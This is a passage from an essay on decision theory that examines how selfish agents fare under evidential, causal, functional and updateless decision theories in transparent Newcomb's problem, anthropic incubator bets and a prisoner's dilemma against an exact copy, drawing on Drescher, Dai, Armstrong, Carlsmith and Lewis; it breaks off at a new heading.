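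The possibility of being simulated changes EDT's advice to one-boxing. If a selfish evidential agent who sees a full box takes only that box, its copy does too. Both instances then see a full box, so the agent has a ½ chance of being the real one and an expected payoff of $500,000. If it takes both boxes, its copy does too, and the predictor leaves the real box empty. Only the simulated instance then sees a full box, so taking both would prove to the agent that it was simulated and would get nothing.

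All of this advantage comes from evidence about whether the agent is real or simulated. The agent already knows what is in the box it is looking at, and a real agent would get $1,000 more by taking both. A thirder who is undecided starts with a ⅓ chance of being real. Taking one box raises that chance to ½, and taking both lowers it to zero.

A small error rate doesn't reverse the result. Suppose that 1% of the time, the predictor does the opposite of what the simulation indicates. An agent who takes both boxes may then be real and see a million dollars that the predictor put there by mistake. A thirder assigns this a probability of about 1%, so taking both boxes has an expected value of $9,911, compared with $497,487 for taking one.

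A selfish causal agent takes both boxes, for the same reason as with opaque boxes. Any policy of sometimes taking one box leaves the agent some chance of being real, which gives it a reason to switch, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both. An agent who expects to do that and sees a full box can infer that it is simulated and that its choice doesn't affect its own payoff.

A causal decision theorist would say that the evidential agent gives up $1,000 for good news about its identity, since taking one box can't make it real rather than simulated. The problem is starker in the game where pressing "sim" creates a thousand copies. If the copies all choose as the original does, a selfish evidential agent presses "not sim", because pressing "sim" would be evidence that it was a copy who gets only $2. The original therefore gets $9 instead of $10.

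FDT also recommends one-boxing to a selfish agent who sees the million, but it doesn't rely on the choice as evidence about whether the agent is real or simulated. It uses the ½ chance of being real that the agent had before looking. If the procedure outputs "one box" on seeing a full box, the real agent gets $1,000,000. If it outputs "both", the real agent finds an empty box and takes the $1,000. Weighted by the ½ chance, the two outputs are worth $500,000 and $500. EDT gave the second option a value of $0 because the agent, having seen the million, had ruled out being a real agent in front of an empty box.

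The two ways of handling an observation give different answers in *XOR blackmail*, another problem that Yudkowsky and Soares use. A house may have termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor sends the owner a letter only if exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying proves that there are no termites, so under EDT she should pay. Under FDT she should refuse, because her decision procedure affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites. With transparent boxes, the agent's decision procedure does affect whether the million is there, so the two theories agree.

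### Which rooms the predictor simulates

*Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* (Drescher 2022) compares several ways the predictor could simulate you. The predictor might simulate you seeing a full box, an empty one, or both, and it might run the second simulation only if the first gives an inconsistent result, such as you taking both boxes when the million is there.

Some people would choose differently in the two rooms. Drescher's "conformist" takes one box if the million is there and both if it isn't, and the "rebel" does the reverse. A predictor who simulates both rooms needs a default for these people, and Drescher finds an empty box the more natural default.

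Drescher tentatively concludes that both EDT and CDT recommend one-boxing once the agent allows that it might be a simulation. Even a small probability of being simulated would be enough, because one-boxing could causally increase "the final payoff" by a factor of 1,000. Drescher puts the probability at ⅔ when the predictor simulates both rooms.

Drescher worries that an agent strongly inclined to take one box would become more confident that it was real, not simulated, when it saw that the box was full, and might then be tempted to take both. But if the predictor has simulated the full room, every real agent who sees a million has a simulated counterpart who saw it too. The agent's probability of being simulated therefore can't fall below ½, and an agent who cares about the real agent's winnings needs a far lower probability than that to justify taking one box.

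Drescher's argument assumes that a simulated agent wants to increase the final payoff, which goes to the real agent. The post doesn't defend this assumption or discuss agents without this desire. For selfish agents, the choice of scheme matters a great deal, even under EDT.

Suppose the predictor simulates only the empty room and fills the real box if the simulated agent takes one box there. You see an empty box. If you take only that box, you get nothing, whether you are real or simulated. If you take both, your copy does too, so the real box is also empty and you have a ½ chance of being the real agent and getting $1,000. A selfish evidential agent therefore takes both, since an expected $500 is better than nothing, and the real agent leaves with $1,000.

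An evidential agent who wants the real agent to have the money leaves the thousand behind, because doing so is evidence that the real box is full. The real agent then sees the million, realises that it is not a simulation because the predictor never simulates a full box, and takes the thousand as well.

| Rooms simulated | When the predictor fills the real box | Selfish agent's result under EDT | Result under EDT for an agent who cares about the real agent |
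|---|---|---|---|
| Full only | The simulated agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Empty only | The simulated agent takes one box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both | Both simulated agents take one box | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The last row uses Drescher's preferred default. The selfish agent takes both boxes in the empty room, again because it can gain nothing there by taking one, and this keeps the real box empty whatever it does in the full room. The agent who cares about the real agent takes one box in the empty room if it thinks the chance that it would also take one box in the full room is more than one in a thousand. If the default were a full box, the selfish agent would get its million, since taking one box in the full room would be enough.

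A selfish FDT agent that keeps its original ½ chance of being real does better. When the predictor simulates only the empty room, outputting "one box" on seeing an empty box is worth ½(M + K), or $500,500, to this agent, compared with $500 for "both". So it takes the empty box and leaves the $1,000. This is the best policy for someone who doesn't yet know what they will see. But an agent that sees the empty box can be certain that it will get nothing by following this policy, and it is hard to call that selfish without explaining whose money the agent is trying to increase.

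### Does EDT alone solve the problem for selfish agents?

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay agreed that the simulation defence of CDT fails for selfish agents, but was "not sure one-boxing / EDT alone solves this problem". The commenter gave no reasons and admitted to not having thought much about selfish agents. The doubt seems misplaced for Newcomb's problem with opaque boxes, where one-boxing clearly has the higher expected payoff for a selfish evidential agent. The doubt seems justified for the empty room and for counterfactual mugging.

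In the simulated version of counterfactual mugging, the million goes to a real agent who never hears the request for $100. A selfish agent who hears the request therefore can't receive the million, however strong the evidence that someone will. Under EDT, as under CDT, this agent should refuse to pay, although an evidential agent who cared about the real agent would pay.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that EDT, combined with a form of halfing, recommends whatever policy was best in advance. According to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), the proof requires that the agent care about the payoffs of others in exactly its epistemic situation as much as about its own. This requirement closely resembles the shared payoff in the theorems about causal thirders, and a selfish agent violates it in the same way. EDT still recommends one-boxing to a selfish agent when the boxes are opaque,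 because one-boxing is good for the real agent whether or not the simulated agent cares about the real one. But the proof doesn't show that EDT recommends the best advance policy to a selfish agent in other problems.

If an evidential agent has no concern for other instances of itself, it is no longer clear that it should be a halfer. Briggs devised a pair of bets to show that combining EDT with thirding can lead to a sure loss. On Sunday, Sleeping Beauty can take a bet that wins slightly more than $15 if the coin lands heads and loses slightly less than $15 if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another that loses slightly less than $20 on heads and wins slightly more than $5 on tails. An evidential thirder reasons that if she accepts on one waking she accepts on both, so tails would bring her about $10 in all. With a ⅔ chance of tails, this just outweighs a ⅓ chance of losing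 $20. She accepts, and together with the Sunday bet she loses about $5 however the coin lands.

But that calculation counts the winnings of both wakings. If each waking Beauty cares only about the bet in front of her, a thirder expects to lose $3.33 on it, so she refuses and avoids the sure loss. Accepting Neal's bets is the best policy in advance, and a selfish evidential thirder accepts them, while a selfish evidential halfer refuses. So in these cases selfish agents do better as thirders under EDT, and agents who care about all their wakings do better as halfers. Armstrong reached a related conclusion, that the right decision in problems of this kind depends on agents' attitudes towards one another.

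A commenter on the essay defending anthropic updating suggested that such updating, which includes thirding, might be correct for people with indexical values. According to the essay, it would be bizarre for beliefs about the world to depend on whether one is selfish. In any case, changing credences wouldn't help the selfish agent in front of an empty box, who gets nothing by taking one box at any value of *s*.

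*Naturalized induction* raises a more basic difficulty for both EDT and CDT. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about has to work out which physical events in that world are its own choices. A selfish agent also has to work out which payoffs are its own. The post exempts "logical" decision theories, which include FDT, but knowing which algorithm you are running doesn't settle whose money a selfish instance of it should want.

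## Would an agent choose to stay selfish before being copied?

A selfish causal agent that knows it will be scanned has a causal reason to bind both of its future instances to take one box, so it would not leave them free to act selfishly. After the scan, though, each instance has a reason to break the commitment.

### Binding both instances in advance

Suppose the predictor will scan the agent on Tuesday, run one perfect simulation of it and then offer the agent the real boxes. On Monday there is only one instance of the agent, and it knows the scan is coming. The scan will copy any change the agent makes to its dispositions on Monday, so the agent can causally influence the prediction. If it binds itself to take one box, the simulation and the real agent will both do so, whereas both will take two if it does nothing.

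How much it gains depends on which later instances it counts as its future self.

| What the agent cares about on Monday | Value if it commits | Value if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The instance that continues its body | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both later instances, added together | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both later instances, averaged | $500,000 | $500 |
| The simulated instance only | $0 | $0 |

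Committing is better in the first three rows and no worse in the last. An agent that cared about no later instance would have no reason to commit, but Armstrong doubts that it would count as an agent. He argues that even a selfish agent has to value some close future version of itself to make decisions. Ideally, Monday's agent would bind only the simulated instance and leave the real one free to take the extra thousand, but it can't, because neither instance will know which room it is in.

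The agent can make this commitment without becoming less selfish. Armstrong lists several ways to bind a future self, including money in escrow, a public promise and rewiring one's own motives. If the agent leaves $2,000 with a friend who will return it only if the agent takes one box, an instance in front of the boxes has a selfish reason to take one. If it is real, taking both boxes gains it $1,000 but loses it the $2,000 deposit. If it is simulated, neither sum matters to it. At *s* = ½, taking one box is therefore worth $500 more to it than taking both. Any deposit above $1,000 leads to the same choice. The simulated agent takes one box too, so the real agent gets the million even though the simulated one doesn't care about it.

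The agent could also get itself to one-box by changing its values before being copied. An agent that cares only about its own body would want both instances to care about the real agent's money, while one that cares about both instances would want each to value the other as much as itself. In the usual version of the problem, giving the other instance a weight *w* just above 0.001 would be enough to make each instance one-box.

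After the scan, an instance that could break the commitment for free would gain (1 − *s*)K, or $500 at *s* = ½, so it would even pay to be released. Armstrong notes that outsiders can exploit predictable changes of preference like this one. Suppose a trader sells the agent a binding commitment on Monday for $500, then offers release for $900 in both rooms. Each instance accepts, because if it is real it pays $900 to gain $1,000. Both then take two boxes, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the real agent has paid $1,400 to get $1,000. An agent that foresaw the second offer would not have bought the commitment, but it would then have received only the $1,000.

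Armstrong also imagines a mystical brand that compels its bearers to cooperate with one another. A causal agent has no reason to accept the brand once the copies exist, but a common ancestor of the copies would want all of them to have it.

### When the commitment comes too late

The causal case for committing fails if the prediction is based on facts from before the commitment. If the predictor scanned the agent last year and has already filled the boxes, committing today can't change their contents and costs the agent $1,000. Beluga's forum post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* makes the related claim that a causal agent expecting to face problems like counterfactual mugging will turn itself into an agent that pays, provided that the predictions also lie in the future.

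The agent may not know when the scan takes place. Suppose it cares about its bodily continuation and assigns probability *r* to the scan still being to come. Committing gains it M − K if the scan is still to come and loses it K otherwise, so it should commit if *r*M is greater than K, or *r* is above one in a thousand. Even an agent that strongly suspects the scan has already happened should therefore usually commit.

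The problem is worse if the predictor scans the agent on Sunday and simulates all of Monday, including the agent's deliberation about whether to commit. The agent on Monday is already unsure whether it is simulated. If it is, committing gains it nothing, and if it is real, committing costs it $1,000, because it has no causal control over the other instance's decision. It therefore declines, for the same reason it would take both boxes. A selfish causal agent has to commit before the earliest moment that the predictor simulates. An agent that cared about the real agent's money could still commit on Monday, since it might be the simulation.

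### Dai's claim about indexical values

An agent is *reflectively consistent* if, by its own values and decision theory, it has no reason to replace either of them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the general conditions under which agents keep their properties over time and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory (UDT).

*Updateless Decision Theory* presents UDT as a response to *dynamic inconsistency*, or having conflicting desires at different times. For example, someone might resolve in the evening to get up early and then keep pressing the snooze button. The selfish agent's Monday and Wednesday selves conflict in a similar way, but its two instances on Wednesday also disagree with each other about who should get the money.

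Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, took up the problem in 2011 in *Where do selfish values come from?* It describes three ways to design a selfish agent:

1. A *perception agent* has a utility function that depends on what it perceives. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, is of this kind.
2. A *description agent* has a fixed utility function over the world, which includes a detailed description of the agent whose welfare counts.
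3. A *narrowing agent* starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

Dai points out that perception agents and narrowing agents both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so neither is reflectively consistent. A description agent is consistent, but humans can't have started out that way because we aren't born with detailed descriptions of ourselves.

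The three designs behave differently in Newcomb's problem. Carlsmith's selfish agent resembles the perception agent. If it is simulated, it will perceive nothing after it chooses, so as a causal agent it takes both boxes. The description agent takes one box. If its description covers only memories and character, both instances fit it, and each cares about both. If the description also specifies a flesh-and-blood body, only the real agent fits, and even the simulated agent acts for the real agent's benefit. The narrowing agent also takes one box, because the two instances have made the same observations and so haven't yet stopped caring about each other. It would take both if it saw a sign showing which room it was in. So some agents that Dai would call selfish are not selfish in the sense that Carlsmith's objection requires.

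One commenter replied to Dai that a brain doesn't need a description of itself, because it can point to itself. A number stored in a computer's memory can point to a place in a file on that computer, and the same number on a different computer will point to different data. This seems a good account of how people are selfish, and it also explains why copying causes trouble, since the scan copies the pointer exactly but the copied pointer picks out someone else.

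The discussion also includes a simpler example than counterfactual mugging. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants the chooser to pick the two units, but a chooser who is still an egoist will pick the one. The egoist has this earlier preference only if it cares about both copies, or at least doesn't know which of them will choose. If it cared only about its own body and knew that its body would be the one choosing, it would have no reason to stop being selfish. Newcomb's problem is a stronger case for Dai because the agent wants to commit on either view of who its successor is.

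In 2023, Dai stated the conclusion generally: indexical values are not reflectively consistent. He added that UDT avoids the problem only because its utility function has no room for such values. A UDT agent chooses the policy π that maximises

EU(π) = Σ P(*h* | π) · U(*h*),

where *h* ranges over complete histories of the world. *SUDT*, a simplified version of UDT for modelling problems about copies, has the same form. An indexical utility *u*(*h*, *i*) also depends on which instance *i* the agent is, and the formula has no place for *i*. If a predictor copies a UDT agent, both copies therefore rank the possible histories in the same way. If it copies an ordinary selfish person, each copy ranks them by what happens to itself.

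So UDT assumes that the instances have a common goal, and it doesn't show how selfish instances could reach the policy that was best in advance. Dai regards this as an open problem for UDT, because people seem to have indexical values. One reader suggested that an agent unsure whether it is the original or a copy could follow the original's interests. Such an agent would take one box, and the original would have no reason to change it. But a copy that follows the original's interests isn't selfish about its own instance, so the suggestion replaces the selfish preference instead of making it consistent.

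### Does the fault lie with selfishness or with updating?

Another reader correctly replied to Dai that non-indexical values aren't reflectively consistent either, if the agent updates on what it observes. Suppose an agent wants money only for a malaria charity, and the predictor in counterfactual mugging can foresee its choice without running a copy. Before the coin toss, the agent would bind itself to pay, since a ½ chance of $1,000,000 for the charity is worth a ½ chance of losing $100. After tails, an agent that updates knows that the charity can't get the million, so it no longer wants to pay, even though it isn't selfish.

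Selfishness is still harmful, though. In the simulation version of Newcomb's problem, an updating causal agent that wants the money for charity takes one box without any commitment, while a selfish one needs a commitment to do the same. Both agents update in the same way, so updating can't explain the difference. Selfishness and updating are therefore separate sources of instability, and an agent can have either or both.

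An agent that would want to change still has to decide what to change into. Dai considers a narrowing agent that can rewrite itself. By its current values, it should *freeze* them, so that further observations don't change whom it cares about. A human might instead conclude that observations should never have changed their values, and *rewind* those values to an earlier state. Someone who rewinds to before their first observation is no longer selfish. The third option Dai considers is to keep an inconsistent decision theory because one values not having an alien one. Dai doesn't choose among the three.

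An agent already in front of the boxes still takes both if it freezes its current concern for its own instance, but takes only one if it rewinds to Monday's values. The argument from reflective consistency therefore gives Monday's agent a reason to prevent selfishness in its successors, but it doesn't obviously give those successors a reason to return to Monday's values.

### Agents with no earlier self

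Some agents never had a time before being copied when they could have chosen whether to stay selfish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an incubator that tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. If the coin lands heads, it creates one person, and if tails, it creates two. It puts each person in a separate cell, and nobody can tell whether there is anyone else. In the decision version, each person is offered a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and must decide the most they should pay for it.

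Nobody existed before the toss, so it makes no sense to ask what these people would have committed themselves to. Beluga replaces the earlier self with a benevolent creator, a part of the incubator that shares the goals of the people it makes and programs a maximum price into them. Let *x* be the price of the ticket. If the people are total utilitarians, who care about the sum of everyone's welfare, the expected value of buying is

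½(−*x*) + ½ · 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*,

so they should pay up to ⅔ of a dollar. If they are average utilitarians, who care about welfare per person, the two purchases after tails count only once. The value is then ½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*, and they should pay up to ½. Selfish people have conflicting goals, so no creator can share them all.

In *Anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong (2011) tries to answer such questions without settling how probable tails is for someone in a cell. Under his theory, an agent finds all the decisions correlated with its own and maximises expected utility as if it controlled all of them. It uses the ordinary probability of ½ for the coin. *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”* describes the theory as basically a piece of UDT applied to anthropic problems, problems about what to infer from one's own existence.

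The theory's consistency principles apply only to agents with the same preferences, so Armstrong adds a principle for selfish agents. If two situations offer the same possible decisions, with the same probabilities and the same utility for every agent who decides, the agents should decide the same way. A selfish person and an average utilitarian who buy a ticket each lose *x* after heads and gain 1 − *x* after tails. Average utilitarians pay up to ½ for a ticket, so selfish people should too.

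### The gnome in the empty cell

Beluga argues that selfish people should pay up to ⅔. Suppose there are two cells, each with a gnome in it before the coin toss. If a person appears in a cell, the gnome there adopts that person's goal and advises them. Neither gnome knows which cell will stay empty after heads.

Each gnome faces four equally likely cases, since it may be in either cell and the coin may land either way. A person appears in three of them, and the coin landed tails in two of those three. A gnome that sees a person should therefore think tails is ⅔ likely and recommend paying up to ⅔. This is ordinary updating, because the gnome existed all along and has learned something that might have been false. The selfish person has the same goal as the gnome and knows nothing the gnome doesn't, so it is hard to see why they should ignore its advice.

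But the same method seems to give wrong advice to utilitarians. A gnome that adopts an average utilitarian's goal calculates ⅓(−*x*) + ⅔(1 − *x*) and recommends paying up to ⅔ instead of ½. For a total utilitarian, it calculates ⅓(−*x*) + ⅔ · 2(1 − *x*) and recommends up to ⅘ instead of ⅔.

A commenter under Beluga's post traced the error to the gnome in the empty cell, using an operator called *indexicalisation*. For any utility function F, the indexicalised function IF has the same value as F in worlds where you exist and is zero in worlds where you don't:

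IF(*h*) = F(*h*) if you exist in *h*, and 0 otherwise.

This doesn't change a selfish utility function, which was already indifferent to worlds without you. But it does change a utilitarian's, because a utilitarian cares about other people's losses even in a world where the utilitarian was never born. A gnome with no goal until a person appears has an indexicalised utility function, so its advice suits a selfish person but not a utilitarian. The next table gives the value of everyone buying at price *x* in the three cases that matter to the person in one particular cell.

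| Utility function | Heads, this cell empty (¼) | Heads, this cell occupied (¼) | Tails (½) | Expected value | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −*x* | −*x* | 2(1 − *x*) | 1 − 1.5*x* | ⅔ |
| Average | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | ½ − *x* | ½ |
| Selfish | 0 | −*x* | 1 − *x* | ½ − 0.75*x* | ⅔ |
| Indexicalised total | 0 | −*x* | 2(1 − *x*) | 1 − 1.25*x* | ⅘ |
| Indexicalised average | 0 | −*x* | 1 − *x* | ½ − 0.75*x* | ⅔ |

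The selfish row matches the indexicalised average, not the average. Armstrong's comparison is correct for worlds where the person exists, but Beluga's answer also includes the world where someone else exists instead. Assigning zero to that world makes no difference here, because any constant would affect buying and not buying equally. The value assigned would matter if the decision affected whether the person existed.

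In the comments, Armstrong defended ½ by treating selfishness as an equal mixture of total utilitarianism and hatred of the other person. A hater loses *x* after heads, and after tails the other person's gain cancels their own, so they should never buy. Averaging the hater's payoffs with the total utilitarian's gives −*x* after heads and 1 − *x* after tails, which makes the highest price ½. But this again leaves out the empty cell, where the agent is never born. A hater values the other person's loss in that case at +*x*. Including this value gives the mixture exactly the selfish row's payoffs, and the highest price goes back to ⅔.

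Armstrong also objected that the answer might depend on the gnomes. If the incubator created gnomes only in occupied cells, every gnome would see a person and learn nothing from it. Beluga replied that such gnomes would be in the same position as the people, so considering them would add nothing new. The original gnomes are useful because they exist whether or not their cells are occupied.

### What remains in dispute

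The two sides still disagree about the selfish row of the table. In the comments, Beluga argued against the post's conclusion by imagining an egoist who rejects it. This egoist cares about the money in a cell only if they are the person in it. They don't regard the person in the other cell as themselves, nor the different person who might have been in their own cell if the coin had landed the other way. They would pay in counterfactual mugging, where the winner and the loser share a past self, but the incubator's possible people share no past. The person in the other cell, if there is one, pays and wins exactly what the egoist does, and the egoist doesn't care whether that person exists. The egoist therefore concludes that they should decide as an average utilitarian would and pay no more than ½.

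The reply was that this egoist behaves oddly on learning which cell they are in. Suppose that after heads the incubator picks a cell at random. An egoist who learns they are in cell B is left with two possibilities: B occupied after heads (¼) and both cells occupied after tails (½). They will then pay up to ⅔. The same happens if they learn they are in cell C. So they know they would pay up to ⅔ whichever cell they were in, but they refuse to pay more than ½ until they learn which it is.

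In his 2017 revision, Armstrong accepted both prices, each for a different kind of selfishness. A *physically* selfish person distinguishes between existing and having a duplicate exist instead, and pays up to ⅔. A *psychologically* selfish person doesn't, so the first entry in their row is −*x* instead of zero, and they pay up to ½. He concluded that selfishness is not a stable concept, since agents who can change their definition of it will have a reason to.

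Both answers have awkward consequences. Beluga concedes that paying ⅔ commits selfish people to reasoning something like Bostrom's *presumptuous philosopher*. This philosopher knows that the universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and bets on the larger number at odds of a trillion trillion to one without doing any experiment. Under Armstrong's 2011 theory, a selfish philosopher bets at even odds. A total utilitarian can still accept the extreme odds, but because an enormous number of other philosophers would win the same bet.

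Dai's objection to the price of ½ involves 100 people and a coin toss. We tell 99 of them how the coin landed, and tell the other one the opposite. Someone who hears "heads" should surely pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. But if they average over everyone they might be, which means everyone who heard "heads", they will pay only 50 cents. Armstrong answered that averaging over all 100 people gives 99 cents. That is the right price, but it requires a selfish person who heard "heads" to care about people who heard "tails", despite knowing they aren't one of them.

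It is also unclear whether a correct price exists. The forum post *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* describes a UDT agent that weighs its future instances half by one rule and half by the other. An instance whose memories fit one rule better then acts mainly for the instances that rule gives weight to. The post uses this to challenge the popular view that the question has no unique answer. If the post is right, an agent's evidence could favour one kind of selfish betting over the other.

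### An agent created already selfish

The dispute over the ticket is only about how much weight to give heads and tails. It doesn't affect what a selfish causal agent does in Newcomb's problem, because that agent takes both boxes as long as it has some chance of being real rather than simulated.

Now suppose the predictor creates both instances from scratch, already selfish. Under Armstrong's theory, both should take one box, because their decisions are correlated and each should choose as if it controlled both. This leads to the same sums as under FDT. A causal agent rejects this reasoning because it doesn't control the other instance's choice, and it has no earlier self that could have overruled it.

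It could still act as if it had one. Armstrong considers a similar case in which Adam and Eve are selfish and have a 50% chance of founding a population of trillions of trillions. They can choose between a coupon that pays them £1 if they have no descendants and one that pays them £1 if they do. Knowing who they are, they value the two equally. But if everyone began life not knowing who they were, and could make binding commitments at that stage, they would commit to strongly preferring the first coupon, because someone born into the crowded world is almost certainly not Adam or Eve and would get nothing from the second.

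Armstrong argues that Adam and Eve should still honour the commitments they would have made at that stage, even if it never happened. His main reason is that this allows agents to trade when they couldn't otherwise agree on a fair division, since they can all accept the terms they would have chosen without knowing who they were. He is less sure that consistency requires it when nobody can exploit the inconsistency.

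This reason gives little support to one-boxing by a simulated agent that was selfish from the start. In a trade each side gets something, but here the real agent gets the million and the simulated agent gets nothing, whatever the two would have agreed to. The trader who sold a commitment on Monday and a release on Wednesday can't exploit the simulated agent either, because there was no earlier agent to buy the commitment. The simulated agent could regret its selfishness only by adopting the standpoint of that nonexistent earlier agent.

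A copy of a person who existed before the scan remembers being someone who would gladly have paid for a commitment, and it may regard that person's preferences as its own. But if the person never made the commitment, a selfish causal copy has none to keep, so it takes both boxes. If it then learned that the predictor would scan it again the next day, and expected to survive until then, it would have the same reason as Monday's agent to bind later instances.

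## What if there is no simulation, or you know which copy you are?

If the predictor doesn't simulate you, or you know that you are the real agent, the simulation argument gives a causal decision theorist no reason to take one box. Carlsmith thinks one-boxing is still right in such cases, even for a selfish agent. His main evidence is a prisoner's dilemma in which two copies each play for their own money and neither is used to predict the other.

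### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

Suppose you are a deterministic AI system, and you want money only for yourself, not for your copies. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, move it far away, and give you both exactly the same inputs. Each of you can cooperate by sending the other $1,000,000 or defect by taking $1,000 for yourself.

| | Your twin cooperates | Your twin defects |
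|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs from Newcomb's problem, so CDT again recommends taking the extra $1,000, no matter how likely your twin is to cooperate. For example, if you are 99% sure your twin will defect, CDT values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000.

Not knowing which twin you are makes no difference. If *t* is your probability of being the original, then

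U(defect) − U(cooperate) = *t*K + (1 − *t*)K = K.

Whichever twin you are, you get an extra thousand by defecting, and your choice has no effect on what the other twin sends you.

Carlsmith calls defecting here "totally crazy". Two deterministic systems in the same state with the same inputs must do the same thing, so either both twins get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. CDT assigns cooperating a value of $10,000 in the example, but an agent who cooperates will receive $1,000,000. In Carlsmith's whiteboard example, whatever you write on your whiteboard also appears on your twin's, and you would fail to make them differ even for a prize of ten million dollars.

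This argument doesn't depend on what you would have committed to before the copying. Carlsmith thinks the case for cooperating is just as good afterwards. The argument also involves no predictor who might be rewarding irrational people.

A commenter objected that two identical, self-interested agents would both defect, so being identical can't make them cooperate. They would both defect if they followed CDT. But Carlsmith claims only that the twins will make the same choice, and that an agent who knows this should choose the better of the two matching outcomes.

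To reason this way, an agent has to treat its own action as evidence about its twin. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which poses the same dilemma for a selfish AI agent, describes "decoupled" agents that can't do this. They update their beliefs about the environment only from what they perceive, and their beliefs about their own policy only from what they do. A decoupled agent could become certain that it will cooperate without changing its estimate of what its twin will do.

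### Lewis's defence of defecting

Leslie (1991) made a similar point to Carlsmith's about an exact double in the other half of the universe. If you want a bird killed over there, you can throw a stone at the corresponding bird here, and your double will do the same. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the other bird's death, and thinks it guarantees results just as well as true causation. He complains that Lewis didn't accept what Lewis's own points implied.

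Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. He allowed the prediction to come from watching a replica of you, even one that chooses after you do. He said the most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament. He therefore concluded that a problem in which you get the million only if your fellow prisoner leaves his thousand is still a Newcomb problem.

Lewis concluded that you should take the thousand in both cases, however alike the prisoners are and however certain they are that they will decide alike. Your choice doesn't affect what your partner does, so you are better off taking the thousand than leaving it.

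Lewis and Carlsmith can agree that the twins will make the same choice and that no signal passes between them, but they disagree about which alternatives to compare. If both twins cooperate, Lewis would say you would have had $1,001,000 if you had defected, because that would not have changed your twin's choice. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* argues that a causal agent is wrong to count "I defect while my twin cooperates" as a possibility.

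A causal decision theorist has a good answer to this. If you are deterministic and are going to cooperate, your defecting is also impossible given your present state, yet you have to consider it to decide. So an outcome can't be excluded from deliberation just because it is impossible. Carlsmith's case is stronger if he relies on the difference between the two impossibilities. You don't yet know whether you will defect, but you already know that you won't defect while your twin cooperates.

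### How the twins differ from the real and simulated agents

Lewis described the prisoner's dilemma as "two Newcomb problems side by side", one for each prisoner. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, discusses the objection that this overlooks differences in what the agents know. If the predictor simulates you, the agents also differ in what they can win. Each prisoner can take their own thousand and may receive their own million, but the simulated agent can get neither.

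| Who switches to one box, or to cooperating | Simulation version | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| One instance only | If simulated, it gains nothing and the real agent gains $1,000,000. If real, it loses $1,000. | It loses $1,000 and its twin gains $1,000,000. |
| Both instances | The simulated agent gains nothing and the real agent gains $999,000. | Each twin gains $999,000. |

A selfish causal agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against its twin for the same reason. In each case it holds the other instance's choice fixed and counts only its own gains. But the twins' case is the stronger objection to CDT. When selfish agents take both boxes, only the real one ends up poorer, and the simulated one couldn't have done better under any theory. A defender of CDT might therefore attribute the result to the two agents wanting different things. That explanation doesn't work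 for the twins, since each does $999,000 worse by its own selfish standard than if both had cooperated.

The cases also differ under EDT. In the simulation version with a perfect predictor, a selfish evidential agent prefers one-boxing by (1 − *s*)(M − K), which is zero if it knows that it is simulated. In the twin dilemma, it prefers cooperating by M − K, whether or not it knows which twin it is.

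A causal agent would also cooperate if it cared enough about the other instance to give its twin's money a weight *w* above K/M, or 0.001. The threshold for one-boxing at *s* = ½ is the same, but cooperating here doesn't depend on uncertainty about identity. The agent is giving up $1,000 to get someone else $1,000,000, and it would do the same for a stranger it cared about as much. Carlsmith rules this motive out by stipulating that the twins are selfish.

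### Different hats and different values

Carlsmith next gives you a blue hat and your twin a red one, so you know which twin you are. He thinks you should still cooperate if your choices are correlated strongly enough and mutual cooperation is worth enough to you. CDT still recommends defecting, as it did when you didn't know.

Hats make more difference in the simulation version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the real agent wears a blue hat and the simulated agent wears a red one, and both know this. The agent in the blue hat is certain it is real, so CDT tells it to take both boxes even if it cares greatly about other instances. If the agent in the red hat cares about the real agent, it takes one box, and the prediction fails as it did with the simulated clock that ran backwards. A predictor could still be reliable about people who ignore their hats, but the simulation argument would give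 those people no reason to take one box.

EDT can recommend cooperating even if the twins' choices don't match perfectly. Let *δ* be the probability that your twin cooperates if you do, minus the probability that it cooperates if you don't. A selfish evidential agent cooperates when *δ* is above K/M. If your cooperating raises the probability from 50% to 51%, cooperating is worth $510,000 and defecting $501,000. In the version of the dilemma Neal discusses, the embezzlers Alice and Sue each know little about how the other makes decisions. He accepts that EDT may still recommend cooperating if each takes her own choice as a sign of what the other will do.

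The twins might also want different things. In another of Carlsmith's variants, the authorities change the copy's values, so that you want to create flourishing utopias and your twin wants to make paperclips. Now *w* is the value to you of a dollar in your twin's hands, and it may be zero or negative. CDT still recommends cooperating only if *w* is above 0.001. Under EDT, the advantage of cooperating is

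*δ*(M − *w*K) + *w*M − K.

If the twins always match, *δ* is 1 and this becomes (1 + *w*)(M − K), which is positive when *w* is above −1. So an evidential agent would cooperate even if each dollar its twin received did half as much harm as a dollar of its own did good. If the match is imperfect, the same agent would cooperate only if *δ* were above about 0.50.

Whether the correlation survives such differences is an empirical question. Carlsmith imagines a light that tells you your copy has already chosen, although your copy saw no such light. Some people would decide that they might as well defect, since the matter was settled. Carlsmith thinks you should still cooperate to the extent that your choice remains evidence of your copy's.

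### Predicting without simulating

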